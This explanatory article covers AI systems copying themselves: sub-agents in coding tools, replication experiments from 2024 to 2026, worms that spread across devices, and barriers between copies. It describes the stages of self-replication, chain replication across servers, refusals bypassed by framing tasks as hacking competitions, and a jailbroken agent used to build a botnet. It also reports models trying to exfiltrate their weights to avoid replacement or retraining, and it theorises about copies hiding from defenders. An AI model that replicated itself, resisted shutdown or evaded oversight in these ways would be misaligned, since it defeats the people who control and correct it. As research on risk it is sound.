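# AI systems that split into separated copies of themselves, and human oversight of them

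## What it means for an AI system to split into copies

An AI system is software, and computers can run the same software many times at once. A company that offers a chatbot to the public trains one model and starts a separate run of it for every conversation. In some products for programmers, a running AI system can itself start more runs of the same model and divide its work among them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have also set up working copies of themselves on other computers without human help. The people in charge of such systems therefore have to watch many runs, sometimes thousands. Engineers often isolate these runs from one another so that a fault or an attack in one does not reach the rest. This isolation may also make the copies harder to follow, to stop all at once and to trace back to a responsible person.

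### A coding assistant with ten helpers

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to search a large program with ten parts for security faults. The assistant runs on a trained model. Training stores what the model has learned in a file of numbers called the weights. To run the model, a computer has to load this file and feed it text, and each such running process is called an instance. Each instance has its own context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has read. The context serves as working memory, is limited in size and cannot be read by other instances.

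A model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness (or "scaffolding" in older papers), to turn that text into action. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a harness that runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes down an action to take. The harness then carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends the updated text back to the model. An instance that works toward a goal in this way is an agent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent more briefly in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop".

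The assistant writes ten short messages, one for each helper and its part of the program. The harness starts ten more instances, each with one of the messages in an otherwise nearly empty context, and runs them all at the same time. Each of these sub-agents reads its part, runs its checks and sends back a report. The assistant then merges the reports into one list of faults.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents now widely support this pattern. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page for its coding agent Codex, gives the example of a code review in which Codex assigns one agent to each of six questions, waits for all six, and returns a single answer. Six is also the default limit on agents open at once, so the programmer with ten parts would have to raise it. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code, the company's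 equivalent of Codex, normally sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the main agent has read, and it returns only a summary. The full record of its work goes into a separate file, which the software deletes after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. A programmer who reads only the main conversation will therefore miss most of what the ten helpers did.

Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents. Codex allows one level of sub-agents by default, and OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out". Claude Code allows five levels. If every agent started ten others, five levels would produce 111,110 sub-agents. This example is hypothetical and extreme, and the user's spending limit would presumably stop it much earlier, but it shows how quickly permitted copies can become too numerous for anyone to monitor.

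Sub-agents are popular, but it is less clear whether they are worth the cost. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had Codex build whole programs, once with a single agent and once with permission to use up to 20 sub-agents at a time. On randomly drawn tasks, the sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on some hard tasks, such as a database tool on which GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. But the newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone on the same task, and sub-agents added only 2 points. The benefit of splitting up a job may shrink as single agents improve, at least for this kind of work.

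### Why copies are cheap

Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of money, but a developer pays for it only once, and the resulting model is a file. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each would be a 200-gigabyte file, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could move in under three minutes. Starting another instance in the same data centre often does not require moving the file, because one loaded set of weights can serve many conversations at once.

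What each instance does use up is computing time. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here is a second sum, also with invented numbers. Suppose a company's hardware produces 1,000,000 tokens a second in total, and one instance needs 50 tokens a second to work at a useful speed:

1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 instances

The company can run 20,000 instances at once, or 10,000 at twice the speed. A firm that wanted 20,000 human programmers would have to find and train each one, but the company trained only one model, and the number of copies it can run is limited by the supply of chips and electricity. Whoever controls the computing therefore largely controls how many copies run, whether a company, a customer or an AI system starts them.

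### Who starts the copy

Copies come about in three ways, and a great deal depends on which one applies.

| How the copy starts | Who holds the weights | Who pays for the computing | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer launches it | The developer, or a company running the model on its behalf | That same company, which may charge its users | That same company |
| An AI system launches it with permission | The company that offers the model, or the user if the model is open-weight | The user, through fees or a usage allowance | The user, usually the main agent, and whoever runs the hardware |
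| An AI system makes it without permission | Whoever's machine the copy has reached | The owner of a hijacked machine, or the AI system with money it has earned or stolen | Whoever controls that machine, once they know the copy is there |

The arrangement is simple when a developer launches copies of a model and keeps them on its own hardware. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, call this a centralised setting and contrast it with a decentralised one, in which users run AI systems on their own or rented computers. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make the decentralised setting possible. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot switch off the instances that other people run.

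The ten helpers belong to the permitted kind. Anthropic tells its customers that helpers' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so the programmer pays for all of them. Permission can be very general. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a single sentence told the main agent to delegate when useful and to decide for itself how many sub-agents to start. Codex does not use sub-agents without such an instruction. A person who gives it has agreed to copies in general but not to any particular one.

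Most of the safety literature is concerned with copying done without permission. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the word self-proliferation for an AI system copying itself and its components, including its weights and scaffolding, outside its local environment. The system might pay for new computing through work or theft, or exploit security holes in public servers. The paper also notes that either the model itself or a malicious person can start the process. If a thief instructs a stolen model to spread, that does not count as permission here, because permission has to come from both the people responsible for the system and the owners of the machines it uses.

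A system can also move from one row of the table to another. Suppose one of the ten permitted helpers rented a server and installed a copy there that nobody had asked for. That copy would be unpermitted, and it would keep running even if the programmer closed the coding assistant.

### Full copies, altered copies and a model in pieces

Strictly speaking, a copy is an instance that runs the same weights as another. Even full copies can act differently because their contexts differ. Chan and colleagues list user instructions, hijacking by an attacker and malfunction among the causes. In current products, the closest thing to a system splitting in two is what Anthropic calls a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the entire conversation up to that moment. A fork and its parent have the same weights and memory, and diverge only from then on. An ordinary sub-agent runs the same weights but starts with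 little of the parent's memory. Codex and Claude Code also let a user assign a different, cheaper model to a sub-agent, which is then not a copy.

An altered copy has changed in some more lasting way. Its owner may have fine-tuned it, changing its weights by training it further on new examples, or may have given it a different store of long-term memories. A milder alteration is to round the weights so that they take up less space. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an early replication experiment, used a rounded version of Qwen2.5-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights, because the test machines had only mid-range chips. Such a model needs about 36 gigabytes at four bits per weight, compared with 144 at the more usual sixteen. Rules against copying have to cover altered copies too, or people could evade them with a small change to the weights. *Large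 language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes a statement by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others whose ban covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

Dividing one model among several chips is different from copying it, although from outside the divided model can look like many machines. Engineers divide large models because the weights often do not fit on one chip. When the experimenters repeated the 2024 experiment with unrounded models, they used eight chips to run two AI systems at a time, so each chip held only part of a model. Removing one of those chips stops the whole instance unless a spare takes over, while removing one of ten full copies leaves nine running. This is the important difference for someone trying to shut a system down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis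 of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, gives the general rule that shutting off a single instance is enough only when the others cannot run without it, or when someone can halt them as well.

### Barriers, sandboxes and oversight

A barrier is any technical separation between instances. Examples include firewalls, which filter network traffic, and separate user accounts, machines or contexts. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. It doesn't necessarily separate the instances inside it from each other, as the ten helpers show. In the Codex setup that Lyu and colleagues studied, every sub-agent kept its own conversation, but all of them ran in the same container and worked on the same folder of files. The container separated the group from the outside world, but little stopped one helper from leaving a note in a file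 for another to read. Claude Code has an option that separates sub-agents somewhat more, by giving a sub-agent its own temporary copy of the project's files. It also has a messaging tool that lets agents in one session write to each other by name, so how much contact they have depends partly on configuration.

Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, correct them, stop them and hold someone responsible. In Claude Code, when a helper running in the background needs approval for an action, the request appears in the user's main window with the helper's name on it. Anthropic specifies that no message from another agent can count as that approval. A helper that the user has stopped stays stopped until the user resumes it, but one that the main agent stopped can start again when it receives a message. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the user leaving the checks on.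 In Codex, if a user loosens the sandbox or approval settings for the main agent, the looser settings also apply to the helpers it starts, even if a helper's own settings file has stricter defaults.

So far, sub-agents have had little independence. A semi-independent copy has its own goal, memory and resources, and only limited contact with the other copies. A sub-agent has a goal written by the main agent, and it can have a lasting memory if the user turns that feature on. But it has no resources of its own, since it runs on the user's account and inside the user's session. The replica that the 2025 self-replication paper takes as its standard is at the other extreme. It is a running, separated copy that has the same functions as the original, can handle new tasks without human help, and does not depend on the original's survival. Most of the hard cases for oversight fall between sub-agents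 and replicas of this kind.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine in a stockroom of spare parts, with a tape that held its building instructions. The machine used the tape twice, first as instructions for assembling a second machine and then as text to copy into it. The weights of an AI model are a loose modern counterpart of the tape, because a system can copy the file without understanding anything in it.

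In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, described "worm" programs that spread over a real network, running in segments on idle office computers and replacing any segment that failed. One night a worm malfunctioned and crashed machines around the building. The researchers stopped it with an emergency message they had built in beforehand. The worm that the student Robert Morris released on the internet in 1988 had no such message, and it disabled thousands of computers. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, an article for the technology site Engadget, Bonifacic (2026) calls the AI version of the threat less novel than it seems, and this history gives that view some support. But unlike a classic worm, which repeats the methods its author wrote into it, an AI agent can try something else when a method fails.

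The ability of an AI system to copy itself onto new machines is part of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term that Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organisation now called METR, set out in 2023. A system has this capability to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. It can meet this definition without stealing its own weights or escaping from its developer, because the weights might leak or a thief might take them. Kinniment and colleagues worried that such a system might have years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies", enough for even crude crimes like ransomware to do serious harm. The four agents they tested, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, managed only the easiest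 of twelve related tasks. Three of those agents could already split work in the everyday way, by handing it to sub-agents with fresh contexts.

Governments took up the phrase at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and added the condition that the replication happen "without explicit human approval or permission". By October 2026 the capability was much closer. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models had replicated from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quoted Anthropic's view that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". There seems to be no founding text on AI copies separated by barriers, and the subject draws on work about self-replication, computer security,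 cooperation between agents, engineering failures and law.

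## How an AI system copies itself to new machines

An AI system that copies itself to another machine needs a suitable computer, its weights, software that can run them, and instructions for the new instance. Researchers first tested these steps separately and, by 2026, had tested the whole process from start to finish. In almost all of the tests, a person told the system to replicate, so the results mostly measure ability. There is much less evidence on whether a system would replicate unasked.

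### Five stages

The system first needs a machine for the copy to run on. It can rent a server, if it has money, or break into someone else's machine. Cloud companies often ask new customers to prove who they are, and AI systems have struggled with those checks. A system that breaks in has to find a machine that is reachable and badly protected. For a large model, the machine also needs plenty of disk space and powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most large models run on.

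The system then has to get the weights onto the new machine. It can send them from the computer it runs on or, if the model is open-weight, download them from a public library such as Hugging Face. Claude and GPT models normally can't do either, because they run in data centres and the harness only exchanges text with them. Such a model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself.

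Getting the model to run on unfamiliar hardware can take a lot of troubleshooting. The software has to suit the chip, the operating system and the available memory. The first try often fails, and the system then has to read the error message and work around the problem.

A new instance starts with an empty context, so the parent also has to give it instructions. The parent copies over the harness and a prompt (the text that tells the model what to do), and it may add notes about what has worked. It then starts the copy and checks that the copy responds. In chain replication, the copy then tries to copy itself to another machine.

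The chance of success falls quickly over a sequence like this. If a system managed each of the five stages 80% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would get through all five in only about a third of its attempts:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

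### The tests of 2024 and 2025

In a 2024 experiment on the "self-replicating red line", researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models a harness and told each one to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. These rates are high partly because the models already had access to the place where the copy would run, so they could skip the hardest part, which is renting or breaking into a machine. The commentary *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?* credits the Fudan system with copying both weights and scaffolding and with changing its approach after errors. But it concludes that the system did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a broader ability defined by Kinniment and colleagues. In 2025 the Fudan group extended the test to 32 AI systems,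 and 11 of them replicated.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the parts of this process separately. Its RepliBench (2025) consists of 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The best of the five leading models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the tasks were in their hardest versions. That standard is fairly low, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries can meet it. The measure makes sense for a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but a system that gets one chance at each step would do much worse.

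RepliBench showed that the models of that time could start machines at cloud providers, write self-spreading programs, and take weights out of simple security setups. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running for long. UK AISI concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication yet. It scored each task separately, so it did not learn whether a model could do them all in a row.

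### Breaking in and copying in a single run

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up pairs of isolated environments on a server with GPUs. In each pair, one environment held an agent and the other a web application with a security flaw. The researchers used a single prompt to tell the agent to break into the target, find the login details for the whole machine, and install a working model and its harness there. The agent had to choose its own methods, without human help during the run. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered test questions.

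The targets in this experiment were deliberately weak. Each had one common, simple flaw planted in it and none of the usual defences. Each also stored its login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt gave the AI system the target's address. The success rates therefore measure how often the system replicates once it has found an easy target.

The open-weight models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre GPU, produced a working copy in 33% of its attempts. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. They therefore did not replicate themselves, and a copy of Claude might well be harder to install. But skill at this task improved very fast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6,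 from February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's falls from 81% to 72%. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse. Air and colleagues could often avoid refusals by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

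The team also recorded how far each attempt got. The table gives its counts for the Claude and Qwen models, again without refusals.

| Model | Attempts | Took control of the target | Got the weights in place | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
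| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

These seven models failed in 194 of 260 attempts. In 134 of those failures they already controlled the target but could not complete the installation, more than twice as many as the 60 in which they failed to break in. The most common point of failure varied by model. Opus 4 usually could not transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them, but the installed model then rarely answered. Two of the Qwen models failed most often when their main agent was supposed to hand the installation to a sub-agent with a fresh context, because often no sub-agent started. The other two, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-27B, failed most often at an earlier step, finding the login details. Against better-protected targets, the break-in would presumably account for many more of the failures.

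Air and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-32B had a 70% success rate in the 2025 Fudan study, where it had direct access to the target. The much newer Qwen3.6-27B succeeded only 33% of the time when it first had to break into the target, even a weakly secured one.

Air and colleagues then tested chain replication. In one version, they saved the state of a machine after a successful copy and used that copy as the next attacker. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With only one try at each hop, it would complete all three about once in a thousand times. The researchers could retry from each saved success, and a real replicator could also retry as long as nobody removed it.

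In the other version, the researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The model broke into the second server, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no information about the later targets. However, the researchers had made the next target appear under the same name on every machine, so the copies did not have to search for it. They stopped the experiment while the last copy was still able to continue. The experiment shows that a model can copy itself along a chain of machines without human help after the first prompt, but not how often it would succeed.

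### Spreading without a data centre

Target machines in Palisade's tests needed a large GPU, which most machines on the internet do not have. Two other groups looked for ways around this requirement in 2026.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that installs an open-weight model on the machines it takes over that have a GPU. On smaller devices it installs only the agent software, which sends its prompts to a model on one of the GPU machines. The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average it spread to 20.4 of them, or 62%, over about five generations of copying. It also used newly published security notices to exploit three flaws that had become public after its model's training ended.

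Many of these 20 or so infected machines had no weights, so they did not strictly hold a copy. A small device would stop working if it lost its connection to a model, but each GPU machine could keep running on its own. Removing any one machine would therefore not end the outbreak, though the network depended far more on its GPU machines than on the rest.

Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, asked whether a replicator needs a data centre. In October they published several experiments, each covering part of the problem. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, had to install a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a hobbyist's circuit board, and succeeded on eight.

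The same model did better at this work when it had records of earlier failures. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a harness that starts a new instance whenever the current one gets stuck and gives it the previous instance's notes and error logs. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The weights did not change, so the whole improvement came from a few pages of text. Access to a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model could not produce useful questions.

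In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. They split a model with 26 billion weights across the boxes, with two layers on each, and ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token message takes about 43 minutes. The experiment shows that cheap hardware can run such a model, but not that a model could do the setup itself, because the researchers split and installed it.

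The spreading test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall that kept the experiment off the internet. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, had to find each device, gain access to it, install Llama-3.1-8B, check that it worked and continue from there. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the other. The smaller open-weight models in the test did not complete the full cycle.

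Two simplifications limit what we can conclude from this. The devices had an open port that required no login, and Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it. The model directing the copying was therefore not the one that spread, and switching off that server would presumably have stopped everything. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call the date a rough estimate. A model of that size could direct the copying from the devices themselves.

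They also estimated what a criminal network of such boxes could do. Kimwolf, a real botnet (a group of hijacked machines under common control), had more than two million devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. According to 量子位, the researchers calculated that this many devices could run 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model and produce 80,000 tokens a second in total, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The first figure is right, but the second does not follow from the measured speed:

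2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

To reach 80,000 tokens a second, each group of boxes would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second instead of 0.39. At the measured speed, the whole botnet would match about 26 chips, and probably fewer, since boxes in different homes would communicate more slowly than 15 boxes on one local network. At either speed, two million hijacked devices would do the work of a few dozen chips. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so anyone could rent the same computing power for roughly $65 to $160 an hour. The attraction of a botnet would be that it is hard to switch off, because no single owner or data centre controls it.

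### Ability and inclination

An AI system may copy itself because a person tells it to. Air and colleagues expect both state-backed groups and criminals to be interested in worms of this kind, and every model that copied its own weights in their experiments is free to download. A system could also copy itself on its own initiative. UK AISI writes that the effects of autonomous replication could range from a particularly bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and may be especially difficult to reverse.

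*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI agents are inclined to copy themselves. The researchers gave agents access to a cluster, a pool of machines on which software can start more instances of a program, and put them under operational pressure such as a heavy workload. Nobody told the agents to copy themselves, but more than half of the tested models tried to, according to Air and colleagues' summary of the result.

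Starting more instances is a normal response to heavy load in a cluster, so the agents may have overdone a reasonable solution, with no interest in their own survival. They also used machines they had legitimate access to. Their behaviour falls somewhere between copying with permission and copying without it, because the owner had given them the means to make copies but had not asked for any. The owner still ended up with instances that nobody had planned.

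Self-preservation is a more plausible explanation for how models behaved in some other experiments. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a different model would replace them. In the same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to take its weights out of the company in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Researchers staged the opportunity in both studies, so no weights left the laboratory.

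In each of these cases, something in the situation gave the system a reason to copy itself. Without such a trigger, the behaviour seems rare. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but the models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Developers now train models to work on much longer tasks, and a system with a long task has a reason to keep running until it finishes. Air and colleagues suspect that such training could give models a lasting inclination to replicate.

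### Which objections hold up

Security experts have been sceptical of the replication experiments, most often because of the models' file size. An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argued that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it would need. This still seems right for the largest models, because a thief would need the weights, which developers guard, and enough machines to run them.

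Upload time is less of an obstacle to copying smaller models. The weights that Palisade's agents moved took up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to four bits per weight, needs about 4 gigabytes, which the same connection could send in under half an hour. A replica can also download an open-weight model from a public site, as some of Palisade's agents did without the researchers suggesting it.

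But a model that is easy to move is usually less capable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a model with one billion weights, in a file of only 768 megabytes, on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model had a list of three devices it was allowed to control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is only an anecdote about a very small model, but it helps explain why the forecast by Zhou and Freeman matters so much. If models of 30 billion weights or fewer do reach GLM-5.2's level, the objection about size will be much weaker.

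Some agents can avoid the problem of size in another way, by copying text files instead of model weights. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents built with OpenClaw, a framework for long-running agents, get their character from text files that total about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of what Palisade's agents had to move. Such an agent could send its files to a new machine and connect them to whatever model is available there. The result would not strictly be a copy, because no weights would have moved, and if it relied on a commercial model, the provider could close the account. But it might still keep the original's goals and memories, which could be what matters most to its victims.

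A stronger objection is that a company monitoring its network would probably notice a machine sending out a hundred gigabytes, or a new model running on its GPUs. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a business with even a medium level of monitoring. The 2026 experiments don't contradict him, because none of them tested replication against a defender who was looking for it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding.

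Even so, noticing an intrusion can take time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in tests by Air and colleagues, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Air and colleagues add that large file transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. Several gigabytes of traffic would be unusual for an infected television box, and an internet provider could spot it, but the typical owner does not monitor the box. So the objection is strong for well-run corporate networks but fairly weak for homes.

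The criticism about planted flaws applies to every success rate reported here. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said the Anthropic tests showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. This is harsh but partly fair to the spreading test, since the devices had no security to break through and the directing model stayed on its original machine. It is much less true of Palisade's chain, in which Qwen3.6-27B broke into three machines and installed its own weights on each.

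Kurtzer's criticism is also of little use for judging what the strongest models can now do. Air and colleagues mention that Claude Mythos Preview had already found and exploited real flaws by itself and escaped from a sandbox, although it did not copy its weights. We can therefore no longer safely assume that AI systems would fail to break into protected machines. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding enough machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. This seems to be the hardest part for a medium-sized model, and none of the experiments tested it on the open internet.

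All the replications described above took place on machines that researchers had prepared. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But criminals already use AI agents to run ordinary botnets. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports on a man who got around the safeguards of Google's Gemini agent by posing as a security tester. In more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026, he used the agent to set up and run a network that controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. The model stayed on Google's servers, so Google could have cut him off, but no company could have done so if he had run an open-weight model on the clinic's own machines.

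## Why barriers are put between copies, and what each kind blocks

The replication experiments of 2026 took place behind barriers that protected the rest of the internet. Barriers between copies have other purposes. Companies use them in ordinary work, both for copies they launch and for copies an AI system launches with permission. When a system is copied without permission, a thief or possibly the system itself decides which copies can contact each other, and the people responsible for the system have no say.

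### What people gain from separation

Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, so a command hidden in a document can redirect an agent that was only meant to read it. This attack, known as prompt injection, can spread between agents, because an agent that has picked up the command may repeat it in a message to the next one. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey attacks of this kind and note that researchers have studied isolation between agents less systematically than, for example, attacks by users.

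Bad plans can spread between agents without an attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how readily one agent adopts another's bad plan. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent received the record of an unfinished job in which its predecessor was about to take a forbidden step, and the single instruction "Continue". In the four model set-ups that allowed a direct comparison, agents took a forbidden step in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks and 40 to 95% of inherited ones. The rate for inherited tasks was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the same thing. The sample is small. The researchers also used a modified model to write the bad records, so the test measures how suggestible agents are, not how often they go wrong by themselves.

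Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from epidemiology to describe what happens next:

R = d × q

Each misled agent misleads R = d × q others on average, where d is the average number of agents it passes its plan to before someone corrects or isolates it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the plan. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after misleading an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents, including the original one. If q is 0.4 and d is 2, R is 0.8 and the average outbreak involves five agents. If d is 3, R is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing until no agents are left to mislead. A barrier lowers d without changing q, and a small reduction can make a large difference. Nobody has yet measured R in a working system.

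Separation also limits what a single bad copy can do. A copy that checks a program's login page doesn't need access to the payroll, and without that access, an attacker who takes control of the copy can't use it to read the payroll.

Developers also have reason to separate copies when they test a model. If a developer gives the same test to 100 copies, and one copy finds the answer and leaves it where the others can read it, the developer may count 100 successes although only one copy solved the problem.

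A second reviewer also needs to be shielded from the first one's influence. If two reviewers each miss an error 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the second just agrees with the first, the figure stays at 10%. *Position* (2026), a paper on how patterns of contact affect groups of agents, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. Better models apparently write more persuasive explanations, which makes an early mistake harder to correct. A reviewer should therefore probably form its view before seeing anyone else's, although copies of one model may still make the same mistake without any contact.

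Barriers can make collusion harder. If one copy writes code and another reviews it, a private channel would let the writer send the reviewer a request to overlook something. Limited contact is also part of the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for using very capable AI systems safely.

### Why an AI system might separate its own copies

This part is theoretical, because none of the replication experiments described above showed an AI system putting barriers between its copies to protect itself. The worm built by Guan and colleagues did the opposite, since its small devices depended on shared GPU machines.

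The simplest motive would be secrecy. Underground movements have long organised themselves in cells so that a captured member can name only a few others. Similarly, a copy that holds no addresses of other copies can't reveal where they are. A defender who finds one copy can still search other machines for the same weights file, but finding it proves little if the model is very widely used. The separation would also prevent the copies from warning each other or sharing computing power.

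Another possible motive is that copies might come to threaten each other. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, treats copying as one of many ways an AI system could become more capable. It could form its copies into a virtual organisation, something like a research institute, though each extra copy would add less than the one before. Because the copies might also fight, Turchin proposes that the original keep a control system that it does not copy.

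The danger grows if the copies change. A program that rewrites its own code while running may crash, so it is safer to modify a copy and start that. But then there are two systems, which Turchin calls parent and child. The parent must be able to switch off a faulty child before the child can resist, and must switch itself off if the child turns out better.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people have reason to fear a more capable AI. "Fear" here means only acting as if afraid. Giving the successor the same training objective would not remove the danger, because systems often learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips comes to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes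 to value casting, so each would try to get the metal for its own method.

An exact copy avoids this problem because it requires no new training, but it creates another. Suppose the original's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself. The copy's goal would then be to maximise its own bending, so copying "births a competitor", as Salib puts it. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for its own actions rather than those of others.

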